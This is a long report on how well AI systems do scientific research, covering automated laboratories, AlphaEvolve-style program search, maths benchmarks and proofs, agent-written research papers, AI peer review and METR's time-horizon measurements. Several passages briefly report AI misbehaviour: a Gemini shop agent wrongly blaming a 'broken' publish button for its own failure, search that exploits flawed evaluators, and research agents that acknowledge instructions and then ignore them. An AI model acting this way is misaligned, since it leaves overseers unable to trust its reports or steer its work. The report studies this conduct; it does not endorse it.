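These figures probably overstate how well the models would do in real research. Half of the ideas were meant to make the program worse, and a model may be able to tell which half. A research group proposes only ideas it hopes will work, and those are harder to tell apart. The results were new, but the eight contests are old and public, so the models may have read about what worked in them. Accuracy also varied widely between contests, with GPT-6 Astra's R² at 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another. All five models underestimated large changes, the reverse of GPT-4's error in social science. Bansal and colleagues did not test people, so the study doesn't show whether any of these models is superhuman at the task.

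### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

A closed-loop laboratory uses each result to choose the next experiment. Adam, the first complete Robot Scientist, was ready at the end of 2005. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how it worked.

Biologists knew that yeast makes certain enzymes but not which genes encode them. Adam looked up genes for the same enzyme in other organisms and searched yeast for similar sequences. It hypothesized that each matching gene encoded the enzyme. Adam then used a logical model of yeast metabolism to predict which nutrient would change the growth of yeast that lacked the gene. It grew that strain and normal yeast, each with and without the nutrient, and measured growth by how cloudy the liquid became. It could start up to 1,000 such experiments a day, each typically lasting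 four days.

Adam formed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. People verified three of the 12 by hand and found that the literature already contained some evidence for another six. A modern literature system might have found that evidence without an experiment.

In every laboratory of this kind that King describes, people decide what the system can choose from:

| System | What people set | What the system chooses |
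|---|---|---|
| Adam (2009) | model of yeast metabolism, stock of yeast strains | which gene might make an enzyme, and how to test it |
| Eve (2015) | drug target and screening method | which compounds to test next |
| SAMPLE (2024) | the range of possible proteins | which proteins to make and test next |
| Coscientist (2023) | chemistry task, connected equipment | the steps, and the code that runs the equipment |

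SAMPLE designs a protein, has robots make and test it, updates its model of which sequences work, and designs the next one. Coscientist, which is unrelated to Google's Co-Scientist, was an early case of a language model controlling laboratory equipment. It reads the instruments' documentation and writes the commands itself. Tie and colleagues list AutoLabs, from 2025, as a later system in chemistry. King reported in August 2026 that self-driving laboratories increasingly use language models to deal with software, manuals and protocols. Each laboratory therefore needs less special software, but the people who set it up still choose the instruments, materials and goals.

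Most of the reported gains are in speed. Hebenstreit and colleagues collected several:

- A robotic system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours, compared with 120 by hand.
- A protein-engineering project took six months, shipping delays included, compared with an estimated 6 to 12 months by the usual methods. Its researchers thought that continuous operation could cut this to one or two weeks.
- A chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days. At half a day each by hand, that is a speed-up of about 40 times.

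The last figure compares the robot, which handled 16 samples at once, with a person who does one experiment at a time. If a chemist could also prepare 16 samples together in half a day, the job would take them about 22 days, and the robot would be less than three times as fast.

None of these comparisons shows that the software chose better experiments than a person would have. Showing that requires a test like the one at Aberystwyth, in which the same robot follows different rules for choosing experiments. Language models should be tested this way too, because an ordinary optimisation program may choose just as well from a fixed set of options. The eight senior biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues interviewed doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing or running experiments.

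### Where automated laboratories fail

Expected information gain is calculated only over the hypotheses a system already has. If the true explanation is not among them, the system can choose its experiments perfectly and still become more certain of something false. This may have happened to Adam, which concluded from tests with 11 different nutrients that a gene called YIL033C makes the enzyme glutaminase. The gene makes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same growth patterns. Adam's model could not represent this kind of regulation, so its hypotheses did not include that explanation. Sparkes and colleagues add that the gene may do both jobs, in which case Adam's conclusion was correct.

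More experiments of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. A biologist who knew about the regulatory protein could have seen it immediately, and a language model that had read the literature might have too. This is a good reason to connect a broad model to a narrow laboratory. But the laboratory's equipment must also be able to test the hypothesis. A robot that can only measure growth can't directly check a language model's hypothesis that a protein has a particular chemical activity.

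Faulty apparatus causes a different sort of error. A robot can send the right command but fail to dispense the liquid, and the failure may look like a negative result. Suppose that in 30% of runs of the 90% test described earlier, a blocked nozzle produces a negative result whether or not the hypothesis is true. After one negative result, a system that doesn't account for the blockages will lower a hypothesis from 50% to 10%, when the correct figure is about 28%. After two or three such results, it may permanently discard a true hypothesis. King lists distinguishing a failed theory from a failed experiment among the abilities that more autonomous systems still need.

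Language models can make the opposite mistake and attribute their own errors to faulty equipment. Helen Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes an experiment in which a Gemini model running an online shop reported that the site's publish button was broken, when the model had failed to click it properly. In a laboratory, the consequences can be worse than a few lost sales, because a wrong command can damage an instrument or waste a sample that took months to prepare.

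Some of what experimenters know was never written down, so no model could have read it. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds parts for his own apparatus, finds that they don't quite work, and builds others. He once worked with a senior scientist who had decades of laboratory experience and could have given useful advice over a video call. Giving that advice would be a purely cognitive task by a common definition, but Toner doubts that an AI system without those years of hands-on work could do it well.

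She thinks that robots suit research in which a machine can mix powders or liquids and measure the product automatically, as in some materials science. Automated laboratories also keep much better records than people do. The formal record of Adam's work contains more than 10,000 linked elements, from its goals to the details of individual experiments. Later systems could learn from such records how a robot's experiments go wrong, but the records cover only the procedures that robots can already perform.

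## Searching for solutions that a program can check

Adam, the yeast robot, typically needed four days to test a hypothesis, but for some problems a program can test a proposed answer in seconds, for instance by timing a piece of code or checking each step of a proof. AI systems have their largest measured advantages over people on problems like these, because they can try many answers and still succeed when almost all of them are wrong.

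Suppose one proposal in a thousand beats the best known answer. If proposals succeed or fail independently, a system that makes 5,000 of them has a 99.3% chance of at least one improvement (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). An expert who spent an hour judging each proposal would need well over two years of full-time work to finish.

This kind of search only works if the checker is nearly perfect. The 5,000 proposals contain about five real improvements. If the checker wrongly passes 1% of the others, about fifty failures get through, and someone has to find the five improvements among fifty-five candidates. Co-Scientist's Reflection agent would be far too weak a critic for this.

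A checker also makes a system's advantage easy to measure. If a system were better than senior scientists at choosing research questions, no score would show it, so part of the apparent lead in mathematics and code may only reflect what people can measure.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind described FunSearch in *Nature* in January 2024 and its successor, AlphaEvolve, in June 2025. Both look for a program whose output solves a problem. FunSearch rewrites a single function, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole programs. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe it, AlphaEvolve works like this:

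1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores answers.
2. The system picks some of the better programs from its collection and puts them into a prompt.
3. Language models write modified versions of those programs.
4. The system runs the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
5. The system adds the best working programs to the collection and returns to step 2.

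The language models stay the same, and only the collection of programs improves. If it held only the top scorer and its near copies, the search would soon get stuck, so the system keeps different kinds of program. One method develops several populations separately. Another, called MAP-Elites, sorts programs by traits such as length and complexity and keeps the best of each type.

A small invented problem shows one round. The task is to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to 20 so that no three are evenly spaced, as 3, 5 and 7 are. The evaluator tests every set of three chosen numbers. The score is 0 if any set is evenly spaced, and otherwise it is the number of numbers chosen. The starting program chooses the powers of two, and the model proposes three alternatives.

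| Program | Numbers chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start: take powers of two | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 5 |
| A: take every odd number | 1, 3, 5, … 19 | 0 |
| B: count up from 1 and take each number unless it completes an evenly spaced three | 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13, 14 | 8 |
| C: take pairs of neighbours, with a wider gap each time | 1, 2, 6, 7, 14, 15 | 6 |

The system discards A, keeps B for its score, and keeps C because it works differently, even though it scores lower. In the next round the model is given both and might combine them by starting with C's first two pairs and then following B's rule. This gives 1, 2, 6, 7, 9, 14, 15, 18 and 20, which scores the maximum of 9. A system that had kept only B might never have produced a solution starting with 1, 2, 6 and 7.

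Real problems are much larger, but the loop is the same. Researchers have used AlphaEvolve to find new mathematical constructions and to establish new results on how hard it is to find near-optimal routes for a travelling salesman. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems, which suggests that much of the ability comes from the loop and the evaluator.

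### Reinforcement learning from checkable rewards

A checker can also improve the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward is checkable if a program can compute it, for example 1 if the model's code passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

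In one common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training compares the attempts with each other. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the average reward and s is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, r̄ is 0.25 and s is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the others less so. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so developers need problems that the model solves some of the time.

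The model does not need example solutions, so it can learn methods that no person taught it. Mathematics and programming offer a huge supply of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly and reliably. A research plan cannot be checked this way, so the reward has to come from a person, which is slow, or from another model, whose judgments may be poor. Training on ratings like those in Li and colleagues' study would teach a model to write more elaborate theories without making them more accurate.

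There is major disagreement about how far skills learned this way carry over to messier work. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra worries that companies could build a very general and adaptable system almost entirely by training it in simulated environments and on their own internal work. Arvind Narayanan expects systems to need practice inside real organisations, where data arrives slowly and mistakes are expensive. He agrees that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view.

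Even mathematical and programming abilities do not improve together. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the highest score yet on its index of mathematical ability, 170, but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A checkable reward makes training possible, but what a model becomes good at also depends on which problems its developers choose.

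### FrontierMath Tier 4 and the Erdős problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems with known answers. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 13%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems used in the earlier comparison, along with their solutions. That access can't explain a score of 97.6% unless OpenAI has since gained access to many more of the problems.

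Unsolved problems are a harder test. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists 652 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom picked 68 that he considered difficult and important. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check. The five models tested each got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

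GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. One of Astra's solutions was a counterexample that cost $218, and the other was a proof that cost $247.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. These attempts don't count towards the official score, but they solved three more problems. Astra succeeded in all six attempts on one problem and in one of three on another. Its 172 attempts on the remaining problems failed. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

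The gap between 97.6% and 3% is partly due to what the tests require. In Tier 4, a system only has to find the right final answer. For the Erdős set, it has to discover an argument and then write all of it in Lean, which can take as much work as discovering it. When an OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem in May 2026, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the ordinary proof could cite.

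The 3% is also hard to compare with human performance. Mathematicians had solved none of the 68, because Bloom chose only open problems. A low score on such a list can still be superhuman for those problems, but it doesn't show how the model would do on a problem that a specialist could solve in a month.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced largely by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarises the company's claims that the model tried about 4,000 problems, so the release covers roughly 9% of them. OpenAI says it fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The average result reportedly took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, though Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*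 puts the share at about a third.

Most of the manuscripts therefore have no machine-checked proof, and OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of errors. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the two others depended on. The company also revised 14 more. Undetected errors could also affect bigger claims. One manuscript is meant to prove that no algorithm can determine which equations of a certain kind have solutions in fractions, but its proof relies on two other new results from the release that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

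The most famous result has also had the most independent checking. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved the weaker claim that none has a real part above 7/8. The proof has a Lean version, and someone outside the company has repeated the Lean check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that human experts have also worked through the proof.

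Epoch AI's list gives a partial view of the rest. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and that many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release. So an internal model with unpublished methods did much better on this set than Astra had in the official run. But OpenAI has published prompts for only ten of its proofs, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the model rather than the set-up.

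The unformalised papers will take much longer to check. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, mathematicians can't tell what kinds of problem are hard for the model.

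### A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that he published 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step. Two groups expressed "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

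Alpöge and Claude achieved this result together, so a capability profile can't list it as something Claude does alone. Alpöge is an accomplished number theorist who had wanted to solve the problem since he was a student, and he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Most mathematicians report a more modest role for AI. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using it, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

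Mathematicians also want to know why the proof works, and the checkers can't help much with that. The proof is so long and rough that nobody could yet say whether it contained ideas useful elsewhere. *Understanding AI* also raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. A model could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

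### Anthropic's training-code task

Some problems in AI research have an equally clear score. Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small language model and measures how much faster they can make the code run. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. It estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

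Speed-ups multiply, so a 52-fold speed-up is almost three successive fourfold improvements (4 × 4 × 3.25). The first is probably the easiest, so matching the full speed-up might take a person more than three times as long as achieving the first improvement. The comparison shows that Mythos Preview is far better than a person with one working day, but without a figure for what an expert could achieve in a week or a month, we can't tell how it compares with the best a person could do.

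The task also begins after someone has decided that this code is worth speeding up. The research organisation METR tries to answer a different question, whether a model can complete a longer project, by measuring the length of the tasks that models can complete.

### Flawed checkers and unimportant results

Writing the checker can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months with AlphaEvolve, discovering constraints they had not thought to state and adjusting the rewards until the system produced valid solutions. Such constraints have to be stated because a search program looks for whatever scores well, whereas a person who shares the goal would often respect them without being told.

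Suppose the evaluator for the number problem saves time by testing only numbers that are next to each other in the chosen list. A program could then score 14 by taking every number from 1 to 20 that is not a multiple of three (1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 and so on), because no three neighbours in this list are evenly spaced. But the list is invalid because 1, 4 and 7 are evenly spaced, and the best valid score is 9. The more thoroughly a system searches, the more likely it is to find a mistake like this in the evaluator. Similarly, a checker that only timed Anthropic's training code would reward a program that skipped most of the training.

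Lean removes nearly all doubt about whether the steps of a proof are valid, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. This is fairly easy for the proof about zeros above 7/8, because the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the release's formalised problems as a whole.

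AI is making it much easier to put existing mathematics into a form that a program can check. According to Quanta Magazine, a Meta system that was said to have formalised 26 textbooks in May 2026 made many errors. In September, a group of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the company said the same job took 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math has since formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that spans tens of thousands of pages, and reports 96 minor errors in 47 of the published papers. More of mathematics is therefore becoming suitable for this kind of search and training. Biology has no equivalent of Lean, because no program can work out from a written argument whether a drug will help a patient.

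A correct result can also be unimportant. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found only seven relevant. Many Erdős problems went unsolved for decades because few people had tried them. Counting solved problems can therefore overstate progress unless mathematicians also grade their significance, as Bloom did when he chose about a tenth of the unsolved problems.

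A proof checker also doesn't test whether a paper credits earlier work or makes sense to readers. According to experts cited by Scientific American, two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August 2026 used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The mathematician Hector Pasten found better citations in the papers he looked at from the October release, but Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts in that release AI slop. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

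Some of the October questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them as well as solving them. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model was already choosing some of the problems, and the proofs alone can't show whether those were good problems to choose.

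## Research judgement and performance on whole projects

Research judgement consists of choosing a worthwhile problem, deciding what a result means, and deciding when to give up on a line of work. All three are hard to score, for somewhat different reasons.

The value of a research question may take years to become clear, and nobody finds out what the rejected questions would have led to. If a laboratory picks one project out of ten and it succeeds, one of the other nine might still have been the better choice.

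The meaning of a result depends on how the experiment could have gone wrong. Suppose an effect has a 50% chance of being real. A small experiment would detect it only 30% of the time if it is real, and would report it 5% of the time if it isn't. If this experiment finds nothing, the probability that the effect is real should fall only to 42%, which is not a good reason to drop the idea. If a larger experiment that detects real effects 90% of the time finds nothing, the probability should fall to about 10%, which is.

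Decisions to abandon a project are hard to score because a group that drops a true hypothesis usually collects no more evidence that could reveal the mistake. Journals mostly publish finished work, so the literature that models are trained on probably contains few accounts of projects that scientists were right to abandon.

Research judgement is hard to train because the reinforcement learning behind recent progress in mathematics and code needs many scored attempts. A research project takes months and yields only one score, which is itself unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

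### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues therefore looked for better reviewers. They gave an AI agent the central question of a NeurIPS submission that was not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. The researchers who wrote the submission, and had spent months on the same problem, then graded the agent's paper as they would any conference paper under review.

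They did this with two papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other about detecting when a tabular prediction model starts to receive data unlike its training data. The main runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, separate compute credits, and full web access.

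The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

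The authors nevertheless rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, so a lack of initial ideas was not the main problem. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. They started with their most ambitious idea, so each rejection left them with a less interesting one.

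In the personas run, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other run, it tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had looked for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the inference "a huge leap". The agent had treated a few weak experiments as if they were strong, which is the same mistake as dropping a hypothesis that should still have a 42% probability.

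Each agent could have another copy of the model review its drafts. In about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. This was partly because the reviews listed the most damaging objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

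Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check that OpenClaw had not caused the earlier problems. GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the earlier result by finding a real dataset, but it also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

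The agents showed no sign of having faked or hidden results to make their papers look better. They dropped attractive claims when the data contradicted them, although seven of eleven collaborators had expected some cherry-picking.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents also had to hand in a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the ratings are a poor guide to what the best current agent would score. The sequence of events is more informative than the ratings, because two models from different companies went wrong in similar ways.

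### What The AI Scientist got through peer review

An earlier system, The AI Scientist, wrote a paper that passed peer review. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built the system with several universities. It generates ideas, discards those too close to published work, writes and runs the code, and writes the paper. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report submitting three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones.

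One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average threshold for acceptance. The team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, but the organisers said they would otherwise very probably have accepted it. The other two papers scored below the threshold. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three ordinary papers would have produced about two acceptances on average. The main conference accepted 32%, and Yamada and colleagues judged that none of the three papers met its standard.

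People also supplied some of the judgement by choosing the most promising outputs at each stage. They checked that the idea suited the workshop and that the code did what the paper claimed, but they did not edit the papers. The workshop's organisers were looking for interesting negative results, and the successful paper reported one. The agents in the Kirgis study also resorted to negative results, so a venue like this is probably unusually favourable to such agents.

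Yamada and colleagues list common failures including naive or underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations of the main idea, weak methods, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations. Better models have probably fixed some of these since. The agents in the Kirgis study handled the engineering well but still had trouble with the ideas and methods.

A smaller project had a similar success rate. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried four times to produce a machine-learning paper with a chain of six agents. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth passed review at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required AI systems as first authors. Recurring problems included favouring methods common in the training data and drifting from the plan when it became difficult to carry out.

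### Different faults from AI and human reviewers

Reviewing someone else's research also takes judgement, and it is easier to study because many reviewers can examine the same work. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) used 72 projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan. For each project, students had fitted a model of a changing process, such as an epidemic, to real data. About five other students reviewed each project, and the instructor checked and combined their comments. Four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with different instructions then reviewed the same projects.

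On average, each agent found between 32% and 36% of the faults that the human reviewers had found. The agents were good at spotting code that ran without errors but calculated the wrong thing. In some projects, for instance, the students had loaded the data in reverse order, or had run a test on simulated data instead of the real data. The human reviewers had missed these faults. In turn, all four agents missed 271 faults that people had found:

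| Type of fault | Share of the 271 |
|---|---|
| Argument and narrative | 29% |
| Statistical and scientific interpretation | 28% |
| Figures and presentation | 22% |
| How to improve the model | 15% |
| Knowledge of the field and its data | 6% |

More than half of these faults concern what a result means or whether a conclusion follows from it. People distinguished, for example, a parameter whose value the data could not determine from one that the fitting software had failed to find. They also suggested specific repairs, such as adding a component to a model so it could represent several waves of an epidemic. The agents noticed that a model had failed but did not propose a repair.

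The agents found different faults depending on their instructions. In one semester, an agent with a checklist and course notes pointed out a missing comparison with simpler models in about 13 of 16 projects, while the agent without special instructions never did. But the agents' overall overlap with the human reviewers did not differ significantly.

The human baseline is graduate students with an instructor's help, so the study can't show how the agents would compare with experienced referees. The overlap is also hard to interpret on its own, since two groups of people might not agree much either, and the individual student reviews are not public. Lee and colleagues call the agents' additional findings plausible but did not confirm all of them. It is still useful to know that the agents and students find different kinds of fault, because an author who gets a review from each will learn much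 more than from either alone.

### METR's time horizon

A whole project is longer than a benchmark task as well as less clearly defined. METR measures length. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gives tasks, mostly in software, to people with relevant expertise and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to models and fits a curve:

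P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1 will complete 80% of three-hour tasks but only 20% of 48-hour ones. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, so the model may take much more or much less than 12 hours to do a 12-hour task.

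METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that how long a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together.

Some long jobs are collections of short tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gives the example of a test with 10,000 easy arithmetic problems, which would take a person 83 hours but is really 10,000 thirty-second tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she explains that METR chooses tasks in which every part depends on the others. Such tasks become rare as projects get longer, because people usually divide a project of several months into pieces that others can work on. An AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by assigning the pieces to copies of itself. Cotra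 doubts that this will fully work, since people on a team benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing up six months of work well might take two months.

Long horizons are also hard to measure. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had only 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and METR had measured human completion times for just five of them. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once in up to six attempts, so few tasks were left that could show its limits.

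The doubling time seems more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The estimated doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, and nobody outside METR has the data to check.

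Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. On 228 tasks, difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and then rose steadily. Increasing the horizon tenfold from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than increasing it tenfold again to five hours. So some of the early growth in horizons may have required less improvement than it appears to on the chart.

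Task length could explain part of the failure in the Kirgis study. The original authors had worked on their papers for months, far longer than any time horizon METR had measured reliably. But the agents did not fail for lack of time or money, because they made their worst decisions within the first 14 hours and had enough of both left to reverse them. The tasks may still have been long by METR's measure, since an agent can do a lot in 14 hours.

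### Newer tests of judgement

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some without automatic scoring. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

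In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Even so, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true only if a design can meet the bar without being useful to METR's staff. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

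Designing a test is a good sample of research judgement because the designer must decide what is worth measuring and what a score would mean. METR's staff do similar work every day, so they are demanding judges, and researchers elsewhere might have found some of the designs useful.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's measurements of their own work

AI companies can observe agents on real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without human help:

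| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to the two figures for each month gives a rough 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. These horizons are far shorter than the 12 hours METR estimated for Opus 4.6 in early 2026, but they imply a doubling time of about five months. For METR's own tasks, Cotra gives a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025 and about four months since 2024. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the tasks may have changed, for example if researchers gave the agents harder work as they improved.

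The writer Ramez Naam interprets the company data less favourably in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks select tasks with clear success or failure and leave out most of the mess of real work. He finds that at 80% reliability, the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His measure is more relevant for a company that wants to leave agents unsupervised, because that requires high reliability.

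Judgement explains only part of the gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work, though. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Writing that code is engineering, and a program can measure the code's speed, so the low success rate may have more to do with the difficulty of working in large, unfamiliar systems than with choosing what to pursue.

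Anthropic's main figure is the 26% of its AI R&D that Claude did at level 4 of Epoch AI's scale in August 2026. At that level, a person still chooses the task and decides whether the result is good enough, so the percentage could keep rising even if Claude got no better at making those decisions.

METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff said AI advanced their research mainly by assisting them, not by contributing fully autonomously, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR considered most useful out of the published report, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual.

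### Whether judgement can be trained

This evidence may mean that the gap in judgement will last. Instructions alone have not closed it. After the pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to spend more time exploring and to get regular outside reviews, but the agents acknowledged the rules and later ignored them. They also asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to improve the scaffold using logs of the earlier failures. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the agents had done in their research.

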